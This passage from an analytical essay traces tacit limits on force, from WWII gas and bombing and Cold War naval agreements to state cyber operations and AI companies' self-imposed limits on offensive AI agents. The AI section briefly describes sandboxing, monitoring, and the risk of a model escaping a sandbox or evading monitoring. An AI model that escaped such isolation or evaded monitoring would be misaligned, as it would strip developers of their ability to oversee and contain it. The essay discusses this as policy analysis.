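Germany's restraint in 1945 is harder to explain by fear, because a government facing destruction has less to lose. Germany also had nerve agents, which are much deadlier than mustard gas and should have made using gas more attractive. Kleber and Birdsell report that the Allies had not guessed what these agents were or how toxic they were until capturing some munitions at the end of the war. But German leaders may have assumed that the Allies had them too, or have worried about gas attacks on cities they could no longer defend. Legro also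 cites a historian's suggestion that Hitler did order gas attacks at the end but officers did not carry them out. If so, the officers' attitudes may have been decisive, though the officers could also have acted from fear.

Bombing is a problem for Legro's theory because military culture may have delayed Germany's bombing campaign against London but did not prevent it. The German air force existed mainly to support the army, which helps explain why it did not retaliate for the first British raids in May 1940. But four months later it began bombing London almost every night.

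Gas in the First World War is also a problem for Legro's explanation. By his own account, the German army was skeptical of gas but agreed to try it because it might break the stalemate. So an army's dislike of a weapon may not be enough to prevent its use when officers think it could win the war. The threshold was also less clear then, because the 1899 ban covered only gas from projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany claimed that this was legal. American newspapers had also described a French gas shell that did not exist, and Scharre and Lamberth think these reports may have encouraged Germany to develop its own gas.

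The contrast between the two wars suggests that usefulness and a clear threshold mattered more than culture alone. But culture and usefulness are hard to separate, because armies' dislike of gas came partly from what they had learned about it by 1918. The Royal Navy provides better evidence that culture has an influence of its own. Until the late 1930s it expected to fight Japan, an island country that depended on sea trade, and it could not afford enough battleships. Legro reports that the navy still did not seriously consider using cheaper submarines to blockade Japan.

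The number of cases also makes Legro's evidence look stronger than it is. All seven come from two countries in one war. Gas counts as two of them, though neither country could have kept that limit without the other. Legro decided what each theory predicted after the outcomes were known, which leaves room for judgment. Legro admits, for instance, that friction is hard to prove wrong because accidents are always more likely in confusion. A better test would need a case in which officers favored a weapon but had good reason to fear retaliation, or disliked one they could use safely.

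### Cuba and the hotline

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up procedures for dealing with accidents, so that restraint would depend less on the guesses of individual officers. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave them a strong reason to do so.

On October 27, 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane lost his way on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole and flew over the far northeast of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters went to escort him home. The next day, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that he regretted the incident and would take precautions against another.

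Also on October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favored attacking an anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy decided to wait, even though he could not be sure whether Moscow had ordered the attack. Within two days, each leader had let a serious incident pass.

Both leaders had to make these decisions while communicating very slowly. American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first long settlement offer, and Khrushchev announced his final decision on the radio to save time. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the *hotline*, which opened on August 30. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular image, so that each leader could write in his own language and the other could study the text. The main cable ran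 through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier.

The hotline proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft toward the area and told Moscow over the hotline that they were only going to investigate. The Soviet navy had ships in the eastern Mediterranean, so Moscow had some chance of checking the claim.

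A hotline cannot help if the leaders do not know what happened. If Hitler had had one in 1939, he would have used it to deny, sincerely but wrongly, that a German submarine had sunk the *Athenia*.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews often took deliberate risks at sea to intimidate or watch each other. Warships cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at each other, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea and then crashed, killing the bomber's crew. Neither government wanted a collision that might start a battle.

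The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972. It set rules for behavior that captains and pilots could control:

- Ships had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and stay out of the other navy's formations. Ships watching the other side had to keep a safe distance.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
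- Pilots had to approach ships and aircraft with caution, and could not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side normally had to give three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered ships or aircraft.

The navies reported incidents to each other through naval attachés at their embassies and met every year to review them. A 1973 protocol extended some of the protections to civilian ships.

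American officials reported far fewer serious incidents after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets stayed close together in the Mediterranean without fighting. The agreement probably helped, but relations between the two countries were also better in the early 1970s than in the 1960s.

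Accidents and deliberate provocations still occurred. In 1984, a Soviet submarine and the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* collided in the Sea of Japan. In 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The United States said its ships had a right to pass through. The 1972 agreement covered only the high seas, so it did not resolve this dispute, which the two governments settled with a joint statement on the law in 1989.

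The agreement was easier to keep because the two sides gave up little of military value. A navy gained almost nothing by pointing guns for show, and both sides could still follow and photograph each other. By the 1970s, both had large fleets at sea, so each had ships and crews to lose. The private meetings let officers complain without forcing their governments to answer a public accusation. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983.

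The rules left captains to judge what distance was safe, because the Americans refused the fixed minimums that Soviet negotiators wanted. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complicated rules may work better in peacetime than in war, and when only two countries need to agree. In peacetime, the two navies could discuss a bad judgment at their next meeting, whereas a submarine captain who misjudged a merchant ship in 1939 could lose his boat within minutes.

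A later agreement between the United States and China, signed in 1998, was less successful. It provided for regular talks but contained no detailed rules of conduct. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. American and Soviet forces had watched each other in much the same way, so both sides had an interest in making surveillance safer, but China wanted the American flights near its coast to stop.

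## Unclear authorship: cyber operations between states

After the collision near Hainan, China and the United States disagreed about which pilot was at fault, but both knew whose aircraft had collided. The victim of a *cyber operation*, in which someone enters or floods computers to spy on, disrupt or damage them, often doesn't know who is responsible, and finding out can take months. The effects can also spread to companies and countries the attacker didn't mean to target, and an intruder who is only spying looks much like one preparing an attack.

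### Who did it, and on whose orders

*Attribution* means establishing who carried out an act and on whose orders. Attackers make this difficult by working through other people's computers. The attackers who hit Israeli water facilities in April 2020 allegedly came in through servers in the United States and Europe, according to CCDCOE's *Israel’s water facilities attack (2020)*, a case file from a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. Some attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that pointed to North Korean hackers, but investigators eventually traced it to Russian military intelligence. *The Lawful Losers*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, lists such tricks among the obstacles to attribution, along with the political risk of naming the wrong country.

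Even a victim that identifies the hackers may not know who gave the orders, because governments also use contractors, criminals and volunteers. Szarejko and Arquilla (2021), in *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age*, point out that these groups may act without orders while the victim blames their sponsor. Some hackers have no sponsor. In 2001 and 2002, Gary McKinnon, a British man looking for evidence of UFOs, broke into American military networks and put about 2,000 computers out of action for days. Pentagon officials wondered who was attacking the United States and whom to punish.

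Blaming the wrong government is a misperception that contrition cannot repair. An innocent government cannot clear itself just by denying the attack, since a guilty one would deny it too. Szarejko and Arquilla add that a victim may not believe a government that truthfully says an attack was an accident or the work of private hackers.

Waiting for better evidence makes a government less likely to retaliate against the wrong country. Suppose a government retaliates as soon as it is 80% sure who attacked it, and its estimates are accurate. One in five of its reprisals will hit an innocent country. If it waits until it is 95% sure, only one in 20 will, but it will respond to fewer attacks, and the attacker may no longer connect a delayed response with its attack.

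Doubt about who carried out an attack can also preserve restraint. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes exercises in which players faced simulated Chinese and Russian attacks. They held back from quick retaliation because they weren't sure who was responsible. One player said they wanted to punish the attacker but did not know who it was.

### Spying that looks like preparation for war

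Hackers need much the same access to a power company's network whether they want to read its files or shut it down. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, write that states often cannot tell whether an intruder intends to spy, threaten, attack at once, or keep its access for a later attack (*pre-positioning*).

American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of energy, water and transport organizations, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denies the accusation. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China has built its hacking forces to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in war.

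A government may also break into a rival's network just to learn what attacks the rival is planning. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma, because the intrusion helps one side defend itself but looks to the other like the start of an attack. This can happen without either side making a mistake. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when a government that finds an intruder in its power grid may have little time to work out why the intruder is there.

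### The UN norms of 2015

In July 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia, China and Israel, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that states should not carry out or knowingly support operations that violate their obligations under international law and intentionally damage *critical infrastructure* or impair its service to the public. Critical infrastructure means the systems that provide essential services such as power and water. Under other norms, states should protect their own critical infrastructure, help other states whose infrastructure is under attack, and consider how hard it is to identify who is responsible for an incident before drawing conclusions.

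On December 23, 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all members to follow these norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks, including this one.

The infrastructure norm is much less clear than "no gas". Each government decides which of its systems are critical. The word "intentionally" leaves out accidents, so the victim has to know what the attacker intended to tell whether an attack broke the norm. Hidden access that has not yet caused damage does not clearly break the norm, although it may frighten a government more than a brief disruption would.

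All UN members nevertheless endorsed the norm again in 2021, and governments suspected of breaking it usually deny the operation instead of claiming a right to carry it out. In the terms Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues use in their research on norm disputes, these governments are not contesting the norm's validity. But a government can also deny an attack to avoid retaliation, so the denials are weak evidence that it respects the norm.

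### Stuxnet, an oil company and American banks

Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. A security company in Belarus found it in June 2010, and it eventually infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. American journalists reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, but neither government has officially admitted this.

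On August 15, 2012, another program erased the data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. A month later, hackers stepped up a campaign to flood American banks' websites with traffic so that customers could not use them. In 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians over the campaign. They worked for companies linked to the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces. According to the charges, the campaign ran from late 2011 to mid-2013, targeted 46 companies on at least 176 days, and cost them tens of millions of dollars.

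The timing of both attacks is poor evidence that they were retaliation for Stuxnet, although many accounts treat them that way. Iran had known about Stuxnet for two years and had newer grievances. In March 2012, sanctions cut Iranian banks off from the main international payment network. In April, malicious software wiped computers in Iran's oil industry, and in July a European embargo on Iranian oil took full effect. The targets of the two attacks, a Saudi oil company and American banks, were more like Iran's oil industry and banks than like a nuclear plant. The groups that claimed responsibility gave other reasons, including Saudi policy in Syria and an anti-Islamic video, but these may have been cover stories.

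Better evidence of retaliation comes from an April 2013 briefing by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which The Intercept published in 2015. According to the briefing, intercepted communications indicated that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear program and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. However, "Western activities" could mean more than Stuxnet. About Aramco, the briefing noted only that Iran, whose own oil industry had suffered a similar attack, had shown it could learn from others. The case that the Aramco attack was retaliation therefore still rests on its timing and method.

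The political scientist Joshua Rovner has argued that Stuxnet caused little blowback, and that fear of extensive and lasting collateral damage need not deter officials from offensive cyber operations. A reply in War on the Rocks points out that the officials who authorized Stuxnet worried greatly about such damage. Stuxnet did little harm outside Natanz because its makers designed it to check that it had reached the right equipment. It is therefore weak evidence of what happens when attackers take less care.

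### NotPetya, 2017

On June 27, 2017, attackers distributed malware, later called NotPetya, through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread automatically between computers and made their data unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data.

NotPetya spread around the world through companies with offices in Ukraine. *Going on the offensive* (Bogaciov, 2026) reports that the Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and had to borrow vaccine doses from a national stockpile. Estimates of the total damage come close to $10 billion. NotPetya also reached Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

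If Russia's leaders meant to harm only Ukraine, the damage elsewhere was an accident, though a foreseeable one, since the program had no check like Stuxnet's. Russia denied involvement, so it never offered an excuse that other governments could accept. The United States bore some indirect responsibility too, because NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that the NSA had reportedly developed and kept secret until a group of hackers stole and published it.

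Nobody has identified a specific Ukrainian act to which NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack in history, was a response. Russia had been fighting Ukraine since 2014 and needed no new provocation. The United States, Britain and several allies publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018 and charged six Russian officers in 2020. No publicly known cyber operation did comparable damage to Russia in return, though Western governments may have retaliated secretly.

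### Water and a port, 2020

On April 24 and 25, 2020, hackers attacked the control systems of six Israeli water and sewage facilities. Israeli authorities said the attackers had tried to raise chlorine and other chemicals in the water to dangerous levels. The damage was slight. Al-Monitor (2020) reports that the attack disabled a few pumps for several minutes, and CCDCOE adds that a pump at one facility ran continuously.

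On May 9, a cyberattack hit the computers that direct traffic at Shahid Rajaee, Iran's largest port, and disrupted transport for several days. Firstpost's *Israel's hack of Iranian port becomes latest salvo* describes lines of trucks and some delayed shipments, but no lasting damage. Iran's ports authority said the attack reached only some private systems.

Neither government admitted responsibility. Iran denied the attack on the water facilities, and CCDCOE notes that as of May 2022 no state, including Israel, had formally attributed it to Iran. Ynetnews' *Israel linked to cyberattack on Iranian port* reports that unnamed officials told The Washington Post the port attack was "presumably" retaliation. *Disruption of operations at Shahid Rajaee Port*, an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' list of cyber operations, states as fact that it was retaliation.

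The two-week gap alone is weak evidence of retaliation. If Israel had been carrying out four such operations a year for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one would fall within 15 days of the water attack would be about 15%. At one a month, it would be about 39%. These rates are invented to illustrate that timing becomes weaker evidence as operations become more common. The best evidence is Firstpost's report that intelligence officials said Israel kept the port attack small to send Tehran a message. That makes retaliation likely, though the officials were anonymous and may have wanted the message to reach Tehran through the press.

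If Israel was trying to restore a limit, it failed. The Israeli press and specialist websites soon reported more attacks on the country's water systems. In August 2026, Israel's cyber authorities said they had faced many Iranian attempts to attack the water sector over the past few years, according to i24NEWS's *Following reports of potential cyberattacks on US water sector* (2026).

### From the port to the war of 2026

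A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility for disrupting Iranian gas stations in 2021 and 2023 and steel plants in 2022. SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* describes the group as "widely reported as Israel-linked". RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* recounts that it attacked Iran's financial system during the 12-day war of June 2025.

The conflict also spread to water facilities in the United States whose only connection to it was that they had bought Israeli-made controllers. In November 2023, hackers took over these controllers and made the screens display an anti-Israeli message, according to CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*.

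The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 11, a group called Handala wiped nearly 80,000 devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. The Cipher Brief describes Handala as a front for hackers sponsored by the Revolutionary Guards, while The Soufan Center (2026) links the attack to Iran's intelligence ministry. Iranian-backed groups openly announced that they were retaliating, though they were responding to bombs rather than to another cyberattack. One pledged to continue until "full vengeance" was achieved, according to FDD's *The Islamic Republic of Iran Attacks U.S. and Allied Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

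The two sides announced a ceasefire on April 7. In late July, hackers attacked more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that investigators thought Iranian hackers were probably responsible and that there was no sign of unsafe water. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that an official memo to water companies mentioned Iran but presented no evidence that it was behind the attack. By August 6, at least 12 states had reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026).

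On August 18, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) called the attacks Iranian without qualification. Two days later, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described Iran-linked groups only as suspects. As with the port in 2020, a suspicion was repeated as fact. If Iran was responsible, the attacks may have been retaliation for the war, but the only public evidence for this is their timing and Iran's obvious motive.

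### Evidence that cyber conflict stays limited

Incident data suggest that most states have reacted mildly to cyber operations. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011. With Benjamin Jensen, they later recorded 192 operations between rivals from 2000 to 2014. Most did limited damage, and few won any concession. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen conclude that cyber operations have not been escalatory or particularly effective at achieving decisive results.

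Researchers can count only the operations that become public, so reprisals that stayed secret are missing from the data. These figures also predate NotPetya and the attack on Ukraine's grid.

Survey experiments and war games have found similar restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with military force against a cyberattack than against other kinds of attack, even when they thought the damage was about the same. Schneider also studied war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Players hesitated to use cyberattacks before fighting started and rarely retaliated for the ones they suffered.

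These results suggest that people see a threshold between computers and bombs, much as Schelling's theory predicts. But survey respondents and players do not have to live with the consequences of their choices. Booth and Reddie acknowledge the same problem with their own game, *Tantalus*, in which 1,090 people played 394 games. Players choose an action, see any threats from other players, and can then change their minds before acting. This lets the researchers observe a threat preventing an attack, which is nearly impossible in real life.

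Whether cyber operations calm or worsen a conflict may depend on when states use them. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, describe four possibilities:

- *Pressure release*: a government uses a cyberattack instead of something more violent. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and the United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead.
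- *Spark*: cyber conflict becomes serious enough to cause a crisis of its own.
- *Pull out the big guns*: frequent crises tempt states into more aggressive cyberattacks, which their rivals are less willing to tolerate.
- *Escalation inversion*: when war already seems likely, a state attacks computers early because cyberattacks work best as a surprise, and so brings the war closer.

If they are right, data from mostly peaceful years will make cyber operations look safer than they are in a crisis. The opening of the 2026 war partly fits the last possibility. According to The American Bazaar, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations, was among the "first movers". But the United States and Israel had already chosen war, so the cyberattacks did not cause it.

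### Can constant contact create limits?

In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a strategy called *persistent engagement*. It now continually disrupts the operations of foreign hackers, often inside foreign networks, instead of waiting for attacks and threatening to punish them.

The main theorists of this strategy, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, argue that restraint makes little sense when networks keep rivals in constant contact, because a state that holds back lets the others gain. They still expect limits to develop through what Schelling called tacit bargaining, in which each side acts, watches the response, and gradually learns what the other will not tolerate. They call the result *agreed competition*, in which states compete constantly but stay below the level of armed attack. The National Interest article *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* contends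 that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran had been operating this way for years.

Cyberattacks rarely lead to war, which is consistent with such a limit. The strategy may help maintain the limit but did not create it, since the limit existed before 2018. The attacks on Aramco, the American banks and Ukraine's grid, as well as NotPetya, all came earlier, and none of them started a war.

Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, accept that more offensive military operations may disrupt and harm rivals, but think they are unlikely to produce long-term stability. The result depends largely on how a rival responds to losing some of its servers and software. If it moves people and money from offense to defense, attacks should decline. But if offensive tools are cheap, it can replace them and improve its defenses as well. CFR's *The Trump Administration's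 Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* argues that Chinese hackers are highly resilient to disruption, which suggests the second outcome is more likely.

In October, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2026) replied in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* that their theory now permeates the cyber strategies of many countries. This shows that governments find the theory persuasive, but not that their rivals have become more restrained. Any such change would be difficult to measure, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without these strategies.

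Cyber operations are also an awkward way to bargain. When British bombers attacked Berlin in 1940, Germany at least knew that Britain had sent them. A government that finds a damaged server may not know who damaged it, what the attack was meant to punish, or where the attacker meant to stop. Intelligence agencies probably understand these exchanges better than the public does, so there may be limits that outsiders cannot see.

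Szarejko and Arquilla would rather make some limits explicit, and suggest the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement as a model. Two governments could agree which systems are off limits and report accidents to each other privately. But a government would have to admit responsibility for a secret operation before it could explain that part of it had gone wrong. The American and Soviet navies rarely had this problem, because everyone could see which ships were involved.

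### More governments on the offensive

Governments are putting more effort into offensive cyber operations. Bogaciov, writing for the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, reports that more and more governments are moving from defensive to offensive strategies because other states keep attacking them. In May 2025, Japan, long known for its military restraint, passed a law that lets its police and armed forces enter and disable foreign servers used in serious cyberattacks. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* describes growing calls in Western governments for stronger deterrence, partly in response to long-term pre-positioning, in which attackers secure access to networks for later use.

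The companies in the Tech Accord have an interest in the matter, since governments exploit flaws in their products and their customers bear much of the damage. But their concern about attribution is reasonable. As more governments carry out cyber operations, a victim has more suspects, and a reprisal is more likely to hit the wrong one. Some people also want to let private companies attack the hackers who attack them, which would add more suspects.

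Valeriano and Jensen share some of this concern, although their data are the main evidence for restraint. They warn that policies authorizing preemptive attacks could cross a threshold and change the rules that have kept cyber conflict limited. In their view, past restraint does not guarantee that states will hold back when their rivals become more aggressive.

### No cyber war, but a higher baseline

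*The Digital Security Equilibrium*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, notes that the global catastrophes experts once predicted for cyberspace have not happened. This is good evidence that states can avoid escalating from cyberattacks to war, but much weaker evidence that the 2015 norm on infrastructure has survived, because rivals can stay short of war while getting used to attacks that would once have shocked them.

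Restraint between Israel and Iran seems to have eroded. In 2020, the head of Israel's cyber agency called the attack on the water systems a turning point and warned of a coming "cyber winter". By 2026, Israeli officials were describing daily attacks on every sector. Attacks on fuel, steel, banks and water followed one another, and neither government publicly returned to restraint. As in earlier conflicts where restraint eroded, the violations have continued and the victims have stopped relying on the other side to hold back.

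Some of this increase may be an illusion, since companies and governments now detect and report more attacks than they did ten years ago. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 came during or soon after open war, and governments usually understand the UN norms as rules for peacetime. Iran and Israel are also unusually hostile, so other rivals may be following the norm more closely. As far as anyone knows, the United States and China have not shut down each other's water or power, although American officials believe China has prepared to do so.

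Even so, a higher baseline leaves less room for error. Szarejko and Arquilla warned in 2021 that an Israeli or Iranian operation might do more damage than intended and provoke an armed response. The April 2020 attack disabled a few pumps for minutes, but the same control systems also set the chlorine level in drinking water.

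## The informal limits on AI agents and offensive AI capabilities

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps and acts on computers or other equipment with little supervision. Some agents have an *offensive AI capability*, meaning they can carry out or greatly assist an attack, especially on computer networks. As of late 2026, most limits on such systems are policies that AI companies have written for themselves. Governments have accepted a few broad principles, but these barely cover cyberattacks run by AI.

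Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish such frameworks, so the limits are no longer entirely informal. But each company still writes much of its own framework and can revise it.

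### Tests, monitoring and human approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches "High", one of the framework's two levels of dangerous capability, if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

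A model is at the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt development at that point until it has worked out what safeguards it would need.

OpenAI tests every leading model it plans to release. It also tests agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only its own staff will use them. It sets indicative scores in advance, but a group of its safety leaders then weighs all the evidence and advises senior management, which can reject the advice. So an outsider who saw every test result still could not be sure whether a model had crossed the threshold.

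Anthropic has had the same difficulty. When it announced a new policy in February 2026, it wrote that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive.

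OpenAI also lists ways to show that a model will not cause severe harm on its own. For instance, people and other AI systems may watch its actions and stop dangerous ones, or the model may lack the permissions needed to do damage. OpenAI calls these examples, not a checklist, so human approval of consequential actions is one option among several.

Isolation matters more because OpenAI relies on it to contain other risks. The company warns that a model able to escape a *sandbox* (a closed-off environment for running programs) or evade monitoring could undermine its control of everything else. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems.

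Rivals can rarely check any of this. They usually learn of a lapse only if the company reports it or an agent disturbs somebody else's computers, as happened in 2026.

### Holding back a model

The clearest case of a company holding back an offensive capability came in April 2026. Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction (Csernatoni and Pawlak, *When AI Agents Attack*, 2026). Anthropic first gave access to organizations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June it gave access to another 150 organizations in 15 countries.

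The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step break-in, though it struggled against a well-protected network with active defenders.

Rivals can easily see a public release, so "no public release" comes closer than any other company limit to the kind of line Schelling thought rivals could agree on without talking. Selective access is a less clear limit, more like "some gas" than "no gas". When a company shares a model with a few dozen organizations, and then with 150 more, rivals must guess how much access is too much.

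It is also unclear what level of skill should trigger such a decision. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its main safety policy in February, two months before it withheld Mythos Preview. The policy had only ever treated them as a capability under assessment, not as a formal category. Rivals therefore had no published threshold for predicting what Anthropic would do with its next model.

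The decision was also not clearly restraint in the sense used here, because giving defenders a head start made sense whatever other companies did. But if a rival released an equally capable model, much of the reason for holding back would disappear.

Governments can also change who has access to a model. In July 2026, Csernatoni and Pawlak reported that a US export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive effectively disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic publicly released a successor to Fable 5 that November.

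### What governments have accepted

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made a broader commitment in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. That promise also covers the warnings a president receives before deciding.

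Nobody outside a nuclear command can see whether a human or a machine is making the decisions. This weakens what should be a good threshold, since the two differ in kind. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the Soviet Perimeter system, which was designed to pass on authority to launch nuclear weapons if the leadership stopped responding. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Human control can also become a formality if officers trust a machine's warning too much to look for errors.

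The article gives another reason not to treat compliance as strong evidence that the agreement works. Leaders generally want to keep control of escalation, and militaries want systems that work, so most would hesitate to automate a nuclear launch even without an agreement. Governments are most tempted to do so when they fear they could not retaliate after a surprise attack. China and the United States may be keeping a promise they have little reason to break.

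The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it, but neither China nor Russia had done so by late 2024. The declaration is not legally binding. Among other things, it asks governments to be able to shut down military AI systems that behave in unintended ways. A rival would have trouble detecting a breach, because it could see a system malfunction without knowing whether the owner had prepared adequate safeguards.

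The UN cyber norms apply to what states do with any tool, so in principle they cover operations run by AI. But the norm on critical infrastructure concerns intentional damage. If a government sent an agent to spy on a power company and the agent shut off the power instead, the government could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had neither ordered nor intended the outage. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines what future talks on military AI could learn from the cyber norms.

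| Limit | Who has accepted it | Could a rival see a breach? | Is there a clear threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers, each in its own words | Partly, from published results | No, the company makes the final judgment |
| Isolating and monitoring agents | OpenAI and Anthropic, in different forms | Rarely, unless an agent causes trouble outside or the company reports it | No |
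| Human approval of consequential actions | OpenAI, as one possible safeguard | Rarely | No |
| Holding back models with strong attack skills | Anthropic, for Mythos Preview; OpenAI, until it has safeguards | Yes for public release, no for internal use | Only for public release |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | The United States and China | Almost never | Yes in principle |
| Safeguards on military AI | 60 countries | Rarely | No |
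| UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure | All UN members | The damage often, its author less often | No |

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some company limits are conditional commitments, like Hitler's promise in 1939 to spare civilians if his opponents did the same. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025)). Under the framework, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

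Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves the required level of assurance vague. The critique also singles out the cyber thresholds as a concern.

Anthropic had a similar but much narrower clause from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly toward a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in October 2024. A footnote to the version in force in 2025 covers the case where another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. If this created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic wrote, its own contribution to that risk would be small by comparison, and "we might decide to lower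 the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI can use its clause only after confirming a rival's breach, but Anthropic could have acted on a forecast of one. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, while Anthropic set no minimum. In theory, a reprisal ends when the other side complies, but neither text includes a promise to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves.

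### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

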